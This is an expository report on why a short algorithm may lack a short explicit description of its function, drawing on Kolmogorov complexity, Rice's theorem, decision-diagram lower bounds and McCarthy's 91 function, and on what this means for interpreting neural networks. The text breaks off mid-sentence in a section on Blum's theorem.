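# Why a short algorithm need not give a short description of the function it computes, and what follows for explaining neural networks

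## Functions, algorithms and two kinds of explanation

A computing system, such as a pocket calculator, a chess program or a neural network, takes inputs and returns outputs. We can explain either the steps by which it gets from input to output or which outputs go with which inputs. Computer scientists, psychologists and AI researchers all draw this distinction, though each field uses its own terms. For a calculator, explaining the steps comes close to explaining the outputs as well. But some programs only a few lines long have results that nobody can summarise without running them, so explaining their steps does not explain their outputs.

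A mathematical function is a complete pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of how anything produces the outputs. Addition, for example, pairs (3, 4) with 7, and it is the same function whether we compute it on paper, on an abacus or on a computer chip. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that computes a function, and a program implements an algorithm in a particular language. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and many programs can implement the same algorithm.

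### Euclid's algorithm, twice

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, x and y. Seiller (2026) gives two versions of it in *Mathematical Informatics*. The first subtracts y from x until x is smaller than y, swaps the two numbers, and repeats until y is zero; x is then the answer. The second replaces x with the remainder of x divided by y in a single operation, and is otherwise the same. Given 48 and 18, the first version subtracts 18 from 48 twice (leaving 12), then 12 from 18 once (leaving 6), then 6 from 12 twice (leaving 0), and returns 6 after five subtractions. The second also returns 6, after taking three remainders (12, 6 and 0).

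The two versions compute the same function, since they give the same result for every pair of numbers. It is harder to say whether they are the same algorithm. Seiller says they are neither equal nor separate. Any program that carries out the first version also carries out the second, because repeated subtraction is a way of finding a remainder. But a program that carries out the second need not carry out the first, because it could find the remainder another way, such as by long division.

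To make this exact, Seiller treats an algorithm as a finite graph. Its points are stages of the procedure, and its arrows carry the names of operations on some kind of data, such as "take the remainder". A program is a similar graph, but its arrows carry the primitive instructions of a particular model of computation. The program implements the algorithm if we can build it by replacing each named operation in the algorithm with a piece of program that performs it. On this definition, one program implements many algorithms, some more detailed than others, so we should expect several correct answers when we ask which algorithm a system implements.

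The function that a list of steps computes also depends on what the steps operate on. Euclid used his procedure on whole numbers in Book VII of the *Elements* and on magnitudes such as line segments in Book X, and it also works on polynomials. The inputs and outputs are different in each case, so the functions are different, although most mathematicians would call the procedure the same.

### Marr's three levels

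Neuroscientists know this distinction from the vision researcher David Marr. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) holds that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out the procedure. He often uses the example of the Fourier transform, which can take a signal recorded as values over time and return the strengths of the frequencies that make it up. The mathematics of that mapping belongs to the top level and is the same however the transform is calculated. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) describes two options at the level of procedure, the fast Fourier transform, which is a serial algorithm, and a parallel method that uses laser optics. The first runs on digital memory, adders and multipliers, while the second needs a laser and photographic plates. (The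 1976 paper split hardware into mechanisms and components, and so counted four levels.) The levels constrain each other only loosely, and studying the wrong one wastes effort. In the epilogue of *Vision*, Marr remarks that there is no use in trying to understand the fast Fourier transform through the transistors of an IBM 370.

Marr's top level covers both what function a system computes and why it computes that function. A cash register adds because shoppers expect a bill to follow certain rules, which together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't change it either, and a refund cancels a purchase.

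Marr also observed that decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, while the reverse is true of binary. Both notations identify the number completely, but each makes some facts easy to see and leaves others for the reader to work out. The same is true of descriptions of functions. An explicit description of a function, as the term is used here, is one that lets a person answer specified questions about the function with little work, without running the algorithm input by input. The questions must be specified because a description that is explicit for one may be useless for another.

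### Neural networks as programs

An artificial neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The architecture specifies the sequence of operations, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs meet some objective. The architecture and weights together are a program in the ordinary sense, because they are enough to compute the output for any input.

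*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network's weights to a compiled binary, its architecture to the virtual machine that runs the binary, and its activations to the machine's memory. The big difference is that software engineers write source code and then compile it, whereas training goes straight from an objective to the weights, with nothing like source code in between (*Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*).

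Language models have translated a few small networks into ordinary programs. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to write out the weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks. Astra had to do this in one reply, without tools. The researchers then gave the weights and the rules of the game to Astra again and to Claude Opus 5.5, another language model, and asked each to translate the network into Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both, one pair of units in the first layer registers the ball's direction, four more work out where it will come down after any bounces off the walls, and the second layer steers the paddle to that spot.

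Nobody trained that network, and trained networks look different. About 4% of the weights in Astra's network are nonzero, while nearly all are nonzero in a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning. No one has a neat set of rules for recognising handwritten digits, and the networks Astra wrote for that task averaged 50% accuracy, against 82% for a crude comparison with the average image of each digit and 97% for a trained network of the same size. The trained digit network is still a program, but we have no short algorithm that it implements.

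Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call it a trivial application of Marr's levels to treat a network's whole chain of arithmetic as its algorithm, because this doesn't explain what the arithmetic accomplishes. Seiller agrees that the full list of matrices is too close to the program to be informative, and proposes a stricter test. Let f be a function for which f(n)/n tends to zero as n grows. A program P has a succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)). A counting argument from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, shows that the share of programs of size n passing this test tends to zero as n grows. This result is weaker for neural networks than it may sound, because it concerns programs picked at random from all possible ones, which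 is not how training picks them.

Even when a network has a short algorithm, the algorithm may be hard to separate from its implementation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur Marr's lower two levels, algorithm and implementation, so a good explanation of a network may have to cover both.

### Mechanistic and behavioural explanation

Researchers who try to understand AI models divide their methods in much the same way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through input-output pairs from a finite test set, treating the model as a black box. They define mechanistic interpretability as examining the model's weights and activations and characterising how it computes its output. Other surveys set a more demanding goal. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska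 and Kwaśnicka (2025) want the inner computations translated into algorithms that a human can understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

These definitions classify research by where its evidence comes from, but explanations are easier to compare by what they are about. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal steps by which a model produces its outputs, and a behavioural explanation describes which outputs the model gives to which inputs. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model that gets its grammar right. "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a behavioural claim. "It first finds the subject, then whether the subject is singular or plural, then the matching verb" is a mechanistic claim, and so is the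 claim that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number.

Explanations usually draw their evidence from what they describe, whether mechanism or behaviour, but they need not. In the Breakout experiment, the two translators worked from the weights and never saw the network play. They found no connection to the bricks, which means that the network's move does not depend on how the bricks are arranged. Their account of the mechanism therefore also established a general fact about the outputs, with almost no extra work.

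Inferring the algorithm from the function is less reliable. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical input–output behaviour may use radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. But if the shortcut ever fails, the models differ on some input, so they compute different functions that agree on the test set. Euclid's algorithm is a clearer example because its two versions always give the same output but take different steps.

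### McCarthy's 91 function

A small example from the early days of program verification shows how far apart the two kinds of knowledge can be even when nothing is hidden. The computer scientist John McCarthy devised it as a test case for methods of proving programs correct. The whole definition is two lines:

```
M(n) = n − 10          if n > 100
M(n) = M(M(n + 11))    if n ≤ 100
```

The second line is a nested recursion. To find M(n), one applies M to n + 11 and then applies M again to whatever comes out. For n = 99 the calculation goes as follows:

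```
M(99) = M(M(110))    because 99 ≤ 100
      = M(100)       because M(110) = 110 − 10 = 100
      = M(M(111))    because 100 ≤ 100
      = M(101)       because M(111) = 111 − 10 = 101
      = 91           because M(101) = 101 − 10 = 91
```

The argument goes up and down before the computation returns 91. Smaller starting numbers take longer, and M(1) needs 201 applications of the rule, but it also returns 91. M(n) is 91 for every whole number n up to 100, and n − 10 for every larger one.

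The proof is short. If n is between 90 and 100, then n + 11 is over 100, so the inner application gives n + 1 and M(n) = M(n + 1). The values from M(90) to M(100) therefore all equal M(101), which is 91. If n is below 90, then n + 11 is at most 100. If the result already holds for all larger numbers up to 100, the inner application gives 91, so M(n) = M(91) = 91. *Partiality and Recursion in Higher-order Logic* (2012) sets out a proof of this kind, by induction on 101 − n.

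Dijkstra (1983), in *McCarthy's 91-function*, thought the example overrated. He granted that the construction is baffling at first sight, then turned the recursion into the plain two-case form by a chain of elementary rewritings. He complained that such demonstrations are "both lengthy and boring" and hoped his would be the last technical note on the subject, but *Textbook examples of recursion* (1991) later proposed theorems about relatives of the function as candidates for machine verification. Dijkstra was right that no single step is deep, but until someone works through the steps, a reader can follow every instruction and run the program on any input without knowing that it returns the same number for a hundred consecutive inputs.

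Even proving that the program halts, a basic fact about the process, requires some knowledge of the function it computes. The output of the inner application is the input of the outer one, so to show that the recursion makes progress, one must already know something about the value the inner application returns. Filliâtre's machine-checked proof of termination, in *McCarthy's 91 function*, therefore includes the full statement of the program's results, which are 91 for n up to 100 and n − 10 from 101 on.

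Unlike a reader of the code, someone who has only that statement can say at once that M never returns less than 91 and that only 105 gives 95. But they could not guess the nested recursion from it.

The 91 function is an easy case because its explicit description is about as short as the program, which nothing guarantees in general. This report examines the thesis that a short algorithm need not give a short explicit description of the function it computes, and that a complicated algorithm can compute a simple function. The thesis challenges a hope that Olah expresses about neural networks. A network's input space is far too large to tabulate; even a ten-by-ten grid of on/off cells has about 10^30 settings. Olah argues that programmers cope with such spaces because code "gives a non-exponential description of the program's behavior", and that people who study neural networks can aim for the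 same. Code does describe behaviour compactly in the sense that it determines every output, as McCarthy's recursion does for the 91 function. But if a researcher has found and checked the algorithm inside a model, and can write it on a single page, which questions about the model's outputs can the researcher answer without running it?

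## Whether a short algorithm is already a short description

A simple argument seems to refute the thesis outright. It has two premises:

1. A program fixes its function completely, because it determines the output for every input.
2. Anything that fixes a function completely is a description of it.

It follows that a short program is a short description, so no function could have one without the other. On this view, McCarthy's two-line recursion already describes the 91 function, and a reader who doesn't see that it gives the same output for a hundred inputs hasn't thought about it for long enough.

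The argument matters for neural networks because some researchers expect to find short programs inside them. In the dialogue *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, one speaker argues that if a network has more weights than it had training examples and still handles new data well, the algorithm it runs must have a shorter description than the weights. The speaker thinks the job of interpretability is to find that simpler structure. If both premises hold, finding it also gives a short description of everything the network does.

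### The shortest program as a measure

The argument succeeds within a well-developed theory. Chaitin, in *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences*, asked how long the shortest program for calculating a given string of bits is. That length is now known as the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies the same definition to a function g:

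```
K(g) = the smallest |p| such that U(p, x) = g(x) for every input x
```

Here p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program.

The complexity of a function g, meaning the length of its shortest program, depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence to a constant. Suppose p is the shortest program for g in language A. Putting an interpreter for A, written in language B, in front of p gives a B program for g that is longer than p by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every g. The constant can be large, since an interpreter may be longer than the programs we want to compare, so the measure is most meaningful for long objects.

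If programs count as descriptions, a function's shortest description can't be longer than its shortest program, so the objection is right and the thesis is false. Rao goes further and equates a function's Kolmogorov complexity with "the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand the function's behavior".

But Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training procedure are both simple to describe, and together they amount to a short program for producing the trained weights. So by Kolmogorov's measure, which doesn't count the time spent training, the weights contain very little information, although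 AlphaZero clearly learned a great deal. Similarly, a commenter on the blog post *An Analogy for Interpretability* notes that a table of winning chess moves would be huge but have low Kolmogorov complexity, as long as a simple rule chooses between equally good moves.

### One number, fixed in three ways

The trouble lies in the second premise, and a single number is enough to show it. The mathematician George Pólya conjectured that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeats count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) The conjecture is false, and "the smallest counterexample to Pólya's conjecture" fixes a number completely. So does this program, which keeps a running total of how far the numbers with an even count of prime factors are ahead:

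```
n = 1, total = 1
repeat:
    n = n + 1
    if n has an even number of prime factors: total = total + 1
    otherwise: total = total − 1
until total > 0
print n
```

The number is 906,150,257. The phrase, the program and the numeral all fix it, so by the second premise each is a description of it, but they are useful for answering different questions. A reader who has only the phrase can tell immediately that the conjecture holds for every n from 2 up to the number before this one, but not whether the number is odd. A reader who has only the numeral can see that it is odd and has nine digits, but not that it has anything to do with prime factors. We can get from the phrase to the numeral by running the program, which takes more than 900 million passes through the loop.

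Mathematicians were in this position between 1958, when Brian Haselgrove proved that a counterexample exists, and 1980, when Minoru Tanaka found the smallest one. Anyone could have written down the phrase or the program, and each completely determined the number, but nobody knew the number's last digit. Before 1958, nobody knew whether the program would ever stop.

Mathematicians who count things have long had to decide when a formula counts as an answer. Pak (2018), in *Complexity problems in enumerative combinatorics*, discusses this formula for the number of primes up to n:

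```
π(n) = sum over k from 2 to n of  ⌊((k−1)! + 1) / k⌋ − ⌊(k−1)! / k⌋
```

The brackets mean rounding down. By Wilson's theorem, k divides (k−1)! + 1 exactly when k is prime, so each prime adds 1 to the sum and every other number adds 0. For k = 5 the term is ⌊25/5⌋ − ⌊24/5⌋ = 5 − 4 = 1, and for k = 6 it is ⌊121/6⌋ − ⌊120/6⌋ = 20 − 20 = 0. The formula is correct, but Pak calls it repeated divisibility testing in disguise. Anyone who uses it is still checking the numbers one at a time.

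In 1982 Herbert Wilf proposed judging formulas by how fast one can compute with them. One of his tests requires an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than the answer, and the formula for primes fails it. *The Method(!) of "Guess and Check"* (2015), which follows Wilf, treats a formula as an algorithm for getting the answer. A formula then always exists, because we can count the members of a set one by one, but for most sets of interest this takes far too long. Speed isn't the only consideration. Pak lists four formulas for the Fibonacci numbers, including one that makes their growth rate easy to find and another that gives a fast way to compute them, and concludes that whether a formula is good depends on the application.

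### Explicit for which questions, and at what cost

A description of a function is explicit, for a given set of questions about the function and a given budget of computing time, if one fixed procedure can use the description to answer any of those questions correctly within the budget. The budget can be a constant number of steps, or it can grow with the length of the description.

Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, use a standard of this kind for logical formulas. Knowledge compilation converts a formula once, slowly, into a form from which a computer can answer many questions quickly. The paper compares more than a dozen such forms by how short they are and by which questions a computer can answer from them in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the description's length. Darwiche and Marquis advise working out which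 questions one needs to answer and then picking the shortest form that supports them. They warn that the most powerful forms are unsuitable for people to read. A description can therefore be explicit for a computer but not help a person, who can carry out far fewer steps.

The set of questions has to be large, or the definition becomes trivial. If the only question is whether a function ever returns "yes", we can work out the answer once and add it to the program as a single bit. Darwiche and Marquis avoid this by requiring a quick answer to whether the function can still return "yes" when some inputs are fixed and the others are left free, for every way of fixing them. Each input can be fixed at yes, fixed at no, or left free, so a function of 20 inputs gives 3^20 such questions, about 3.5 billion. Adding all those answers to the program would make the description far too long.

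The thesis is that in many useful description languages, some functions with short programs have only long descriptions. A language is useful here if its descriptions are explicit for questions that someone wants to answer. This is only a claim that such functions exist. The 91 function isn't one of them, and the function a particular neural network computes may or may not be.

Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that supports the thesis for these questions. Unless NP ⊆ P/poly, no conversion can turn every logical formula into a form that has polynomial length and allows all the questions to be answered in polynomial time. This inclusion would mean that circuits of polynomial size could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Darwiche and Marquis consider that very unlikely, though nobody has disproved it. For some narrower languages, such as certain decision diagrams,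 mathematicians have proved gaps in length without relying on an unproven assumption.

### A gap at every speed limit

The broadest description language is the set of all programs, but even in this language a short algorithm may not be a short description once we limit how long programs can run. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given number of steps. It also applies to yes-or-no functions, because we can write a function's outputs as a string with one bit for each possible input. For a function of 20 yes-or-no inputs, this string has 2^20, or 1,048,576, bits.

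Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, proved that for any computable time limit, a fixed fraction of the strings with very short programs are almost incompressible within the limit. (This holds for all sufficiently long strings, and the fraction depends on the limit.) Their proof constructs such strings. For our table and a limit of a trillion steps, the construction goes like this:

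1. Run every program shorter than 1,048,566 bits for a trillion steps.
2. Cross off every table that one of these programs prints. There are fewer than 2^1,048,566 such programs, so this removes fewer than one table in a thousand.
3. Print the first table that is left.

These instructions fit into a short program, so the table they produce has a short program. But no program shorter than 1,048,566 bits can print that table within a trillion steps, because step 2 would have removed the table. Both claims are true because the short program takes vastly more than a trillion steps to run.

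A short program can't compute single entries of this table quickly either. If it could compute any one entry within 900,000 steps, we could run it on all 1,048,576 inputs and print the whole table in under a trillion steps. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that needs no fixed time limit, because it adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. By Levin's measure, the three-step construction comes to more than a million bits, about the same as writing out the table.

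This proves the thesis for one description language, fast programs, but the proof relies on functions that have no practical use and whose short programs are impractically slow. A neural network computes each output quickly, so if its function has no short explicit description, the hard questions must be about many inputs at once.

### Why counting functions is not enough

An easier argument shows that most functions have no short description, but that is a different claim. The values of n yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 2^n ways, and a function can give either answer for each combination, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. That makes 16 functions of two inputs, about 4.3 billion of five, and 2^1,048,576 of twenty. But there are only 2^(k+1) − 1 strings of k bits or fewer, and each can describe at most one function. So fewer than one in a thousand functions of twenty inputs has a description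 more than ten bits shorter than the full table of its answers. This is true in every description language, including programs with no time limit.

But the functions in this argument have no short programs, so they have no size gap. The thesis is about the small minority of functions whose programs are short compared with their tables, and every neural network ever stored computes one of these. For example, a network that answers yes or no about a ten-by-ten grid of on/off cells has a table of about 10^30 bits, far larger than any file of weights. Rao's conclusion that random functions are inherently unexplainable is fair, but it gives us no reason to think that trained networks are unexplainable too.

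### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, applies to any property that some computable functions have and others lack, such as returning "yes" for at least one input. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its function has the property. This may look like a much stronger reason for pessimism.

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever returns "yes". If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P halts. We would write a new program that ignores its input, runs P, and then returns "yes". The new program returns "yes" exactly if P halts, so checking it would settle whether P halts. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every program.

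Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, sum up the result by calling programs "completely nontransparent". They stress that it concerns only what programs compute, not how they run. For example, we can decide whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776 by running it for seven steps.

We can still prove things about some programs without running them. For example, a short induction gives every value of the 91 function. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs.

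Rice's theorem also doesn't apply directly to a network with finitely many inputs. If the network takes images of a fixed size, or texts up to a fixed length, we could in principle try every input and answer any question about its outputs, but this would take too long. At a billion grids per second, trying every ten-by-ten grid would take about 40 trillion years.

Nobody knows how much of this work we could avoid by looking inside. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) studies the question for circuits made of simple logical operations. Someone who can only submit inputs needs on the order of 2^n attempts to find out whether a function of n inputs ever returns "yes". For someone who has the circuit, this task is the Circuit-SAT problem, and nobody has proved that it must take anywhere near that long. The Black-Box Hypothesis is the conjecture that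 if someone with the circuit can efficiently decide whether its function has some property, then so can someone who knows only the circuit's size and can submit inputs. A proof of this conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

Impagliazzo and colleagues suspect that the hypothesis is false if and only if Circuit-SAT is fairly easy, and they prove part of this. Suppose there is a fast test for some property of circuits. Suppose also that a known function has a small circuit, and that changing the function's output on any one of a great many inputs would change the test result. To find out whether another circuit ever returns "yes", they modify it so that it returns "yes" on at most one input, then combine it with the known function so that a "yes" flips one of the function's outputs. If the test result changes, the circuit returns "yes" on some input.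 A fast test for such a property would therefore give a faster way to solve Circuit-SAT.

Hemaspaandra and Rothe give evidence that many other questions are hard too. The questions are whether the number of inputs for which a circuit returns "yes" belongs to a particular set of whole numbers, for example whether that number is odd, zero, or over a thousand. They prove that every such question, unless the set is empty or contains all whole numbers, is at least as hard as any problem with at most a fixed number of solutions, each quick to check. Goldberg and colleagues describe circuits whose gates compare a weighted sum with a threshold as a discrete analogue of neural networks, so networks can pose the same difficulties. But all these results are about the hardest circuits of a given size, and a particular trained network may be much easier.

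### Whether explicitness depends only on the reader

Someone might reply that if "explicit" depends on a time budget, it describes the reader's ability, not the function. A fast enough reader would see at a glance that McCarthy's recursion gives a row of 91s. *Explicitness with psychological ground* discusses a similar dispute over whether the explicitness of information in a mind or machine depends on how the information is laid out or how it is processed. The paper defends an intermediate position that keeps a requirement on structure but allows degrees of explicitness.

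Much of the reply is correct. Finzi and colleagues define information relative to the observer's computing power. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator looks like noise to an observer who has limited time and lacks the seed (the generator's short random input), but anyone with the seed can reproduce every bit.

But the thesis still holds for a reader with any computable time limit, because the theorem of Daylight and colleagues covers every such limit. A faster reader can handle some functions that a slower one can't, but there are always others that are too hard for the faster reader too.

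An older result, Barzdins's lemma from 1968, gives a single example that works for every computable time limit. Suppose a program prints whole numbers forever, in no particular order, and we want to know which of the first million numbers it ever prints. With unlimited time, we need only the program and a count of how many of those million it prints, which takes about 20 bits to write down. We run the program until that many of them have appeared, and then we know that the rest never will. Barzdins proved that for some such programs, the shortest description of the first n answers grows in proportion to n if the answers must be recovered from it within any computable time limit.

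A reader could get around this by already knowing the answers. For any function, we could design a programming language in which a one-bit program computes it, by building the function's table into the interpreter. The invariance theorem allows this because its constant can be as large as the table. But this only moves the long description into the reader's prior knowledge, and it works only for functions the reader has prepared for. The definition therefore requires one fixed procedure for the whole language. Once the procedure, the questions and the budget are fixed, the length of a function's shortest explicit description does not depend on who is reading.

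## Proven gaps between program size and explicit description

The size gap of a function is the difference in length between its shortest program and its shortest explicit description. Mathematicians have proved that this gap is enormous for a few functions, without relying on any unproved assumption. Each proof concerns a particular description language, and the gap can vanish if the language changes.

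### Parity as a list of rules

The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A two-line loop computes it, leaving the answer in p:

```
p = 0
for each bit b: if b = 1, replace p with 1 − p
```

Suppose we want to write parity as a list of rules instead. Each rule requires some bits to be 1 and others to be 0, and may leave the rest open. The function returns 1 if the input satisfies at least one rule. Logicians call such a list a disjunctive normal form (DNF), or an OR of ANDs. A DNF is explicit for a useful kind of question, namely whether the function can still return 1 after we fix some of the bits. To answer it, we only have to look for a rule that doesn't conflict with those bits.

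Parity needs 2^(n−1) rules. If a rule did not specify one of the bits, flipping that bit in an input that satisfies the rule would give another input that satisfies it, and the list would return 1 for both. But flipping one bit always changes the parity, so the list would be wrong. Every rule must therefore specify all n bits, and only one input can satisfy it. Half of the 2^n inputs have an odd number of 1s, and each needs its own rule. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) gives the same argument for the mirror-image form, an AND of ORs, which is just as long. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a proof of the result for rule lists in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

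For four bits, the list has eight rules:

```
1000   0100   0010   0001
1110   1101   1011   0111
```

The first rule requires the first bit to be 1 and the other three to be 0. No shorter list works, because combining two rules would leave a bit unspecified. The list has eight rules for four bits and about 6 × 10^29 for 100 bits, while the loop is still two lines long.

A decision tree is even longer. It reads one bit at a time, branches on that bit's value, and gives the function's output at the end of each branch, called a leaf. A branch that stopped before reading every bit would give the same output for two inputs that differ only in an unread bit, and one of those outputs would be wrong. So every branch reads all n bits, and the tree has 2^n leaves, or 16 for four bits.

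Adding a few more layers of logic, such as an OR of ANDs of ORs, makes a circuit for parity smaller but still very large. *Separating Circuits* (2021) presents Johan Håstad's theorem that a parity circuit with d alternating layers of ANDs and ORs needs at least 2^(n^(1/(d−1))/10) gates. With three layers and a million bits, that is at least 2^100 gates.

### Parity as a decision diagram

The decision tree for parity is very repetitive. After two bits, for example, the branches for 00 and 11 continue identically because both have an even number of 1s. If the two branches lead to the same node, the diagram needs only one copy of what follows.

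An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a decision tree with this kind of sharing, in which every path reads the bits in the same order but may skip bits that don't matter. Bryant (1986) proved in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* that, for any given order, each function has exactly one smallest diagram.

The OBDD for parity has one node for the first bit and two for each later bit, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A 1 switches the path between even and odd, and a 0 leaves it where it is. Two end nodes for the outputs bring the total to 2n + 1, which is nine nodes for four bits and 201 for a hundred. Darwiche and Marquis use parity as their example of a function that has a short OBDD but needs an exponentially long rule list.

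OBDDs are also explicit for more questions than rule lists are. Given a function's smallest diagram, Bryant's methods take about n steps to find an input for which the function returns 1, and a number of steps proportional to the number of nodes to count all such inputs. One way to count them is to label the end nodes 0 and 1, then work backwards, labelling each node with the average of the labels on the two nodes it leads to. The label on the starting node is the share of inputs for which the function returns 1. For parity, every node except the end nodes gets the label 1/2, so the function returns 1 for 8 of the 16 four-bit inputs. Comparing two functions' smallest diagrams for the same order is enough to check whether the functions are the same.

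So parity has a short explicit description in another language, one that lets us answer more questions about a function than the language in which parity's description is so long. Likewise, if explaining a model takes a very large decision tree or a very long list of rules, the model's behaviour may be complicated, or trees and rules may just be a poor way to write it down.

The order in which an OBDD reads the bits can matter just as much. Bryant gives the example of a function that takes several pairs of bits and returns 1 if both bits in at least one pair are 1. With three pairs, the diagram has 8 nodes if it reads the pairs one after another, but 16 if it reads the first bit of every pair before any of the second bits. With n pairs, it has 2n + 2 nodes in the first order and 2^(n+1) in the second, which for 50 pairs is 102 and about 2 × 10^15.

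An OBDD's current node is its only record of the bits it has read. In the good order, the node has to record only whether a complete pair has already appeared and, within a pair, the first bit. In the bad order, it has to record the first bit of every pair, which takes a different node for each of the 2^n combinations.

### The middle bit of a product

For multiplication, every order is bad. The school method is short. In binary, you write a shifted copy of one number for each 1 in the other, then add the copies. For example, 1101 × 1011 (13 × 11) is 1101 + 11010 + 1101000 = 10001111 (143). A circuit that does this for two n-bit numbers needs about n² one-bit adders, so for 128-bit numbers it has roughly 100,000 logic gates.

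The product of two n-bit numbers has up to 2n bits, and the middle bit is the nth from the right. In the example, it is the fourth bit, which is 1. An OBDD for the middle bit takes two numbers and determines whether that bit of their product is 1.

Bryant's 1986 paper proves a slightly weaker result, that for every reading order, at least one bit of the product needs a diagram with 2^(n/8) or more nodes. The proof relies on the fact that multiplying by a power of two only shifts the digits. If one factor has a single 1, the position of that 1 determines which digit of the other factor ends up in a given place in the product. The argument then runs as follows:

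1. Take any order and stop halfway, when the diagram has read n of the 2n input bits. It must have read at least half the bits of one factor, which we call the data. At least half the bits of the other factor, the control, are then still unread.
2. This gives at least n/2 × n/2 = n²/4 pairs of a data bit already read and a control bit still to come.
3. Each pair corresponds to one place in the product, where the data bit will appear if that control bit is the only 1. There are fewer than 2n such places, so at least one of them has n/8 or more pairs.
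4. For that place, any of those n/8 data bits may turn out to be the answer. The diagram must keep a record of all of them, so it needs a different node for each of their 2^(n/8) combinations.

In 1991 Bryant proved that an OBDD for the middle bit of the product needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes in every order. This rules out the possibility, left open by the previous result, that each bit has a good order of its own. Bollig explains in *Integer Multiplication and the Complexity of Binary Decision Diagrams* that Bryant's proof uses products in which one factor has two 1s, so the product is the sum of two shifted copies of the other factor.

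The bound is exponential, but for 64-bit numbers it is only 256 nodes. Woelfel (2000), in *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing*, used a much wider choice of factors to raise it to 2^(n/2)/96, and later sharpened this to 2^(n/2)/61 − 4. By this bound, the middle bit needs more than 70 million nodes for 64-bit numbers and more than 3 × 10^17 for 128-bit numbers. The true sizes may be far greater. Bollig reports that for one natural order, which takes bits alternately from the two numbers, starting with the lowest, the diagram for 64-bit numbers has more than 1.62 × 10^21 nodes. Researchers believe this is one of the best orders, but nobody has proved it.

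Again, the gap depends on the language. An OBDD reads each bit at most once, whereas the school method goes back to the same digits many times. Wegener and Woelfel (2004), in *New Results on the Complexity of the Middle Bit of Multiplication*, point out that the school method needs working memory proportional only to the logarithm of n. A decision diagram that may read bits repeatedly and in any order can therefore compute the middle bit with a number of nodes that grows only as a fixed power of n. The best lower bound they could prove for such diagrams grows only in proportion to n^(3/2)/log n. But these diagrams don't allow quick answers to the questions that make OBDDs useful. For instance, counting by averages goes wrong if a path can read the same bit twice, because the second reading isn't an independent choice.

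Some questions about multiplication can be answered efficiently even though it has no short OBDD. Chip designers need to prove that a circuit multiplies correctly, and for years they had trouble doing so. In *Toward Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, Beame and Liew (2019) note that a multiplier can be written as an AND of ORs whose length grows only with n², if each intermediate result gets its own variable. Yet in 2016 no known technique that worked from such formulas could check that a × b = b × a for numbers longer than 16 bits. Beame and Liew proved that short proofs of this and similar identities exist for the most common multiplier designs. Other researchers, using algebra instead of logic, verified 64-bit multipliers in under ten minutes. A proof about the algorithm may therefore answer one important question, even if every description that answers a whole family of questions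 is too long to store.

### Programs that are sure to halt

Most programming languages allow loops that might never end. If a language instead requires each loop's number of repetitions to be set before the loop starts, every program in it halts. The functions such a language can compute are called the primitive recursive functions. They include addition, multiplication, testing for primes and almost everything else that people compute in practice.

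In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that this guarantee can make programs arbitrarily longer. *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (Hartmanis and Hopcroft, 1971) gives a version of his theorem. For any computable function f, such as m^2 or 2^m, some primitive recursive function has a general program of some length m but no program shorter than f(m) in the cautious language.

To see how this can happen, consider a program in a general language that carries out these instructions:

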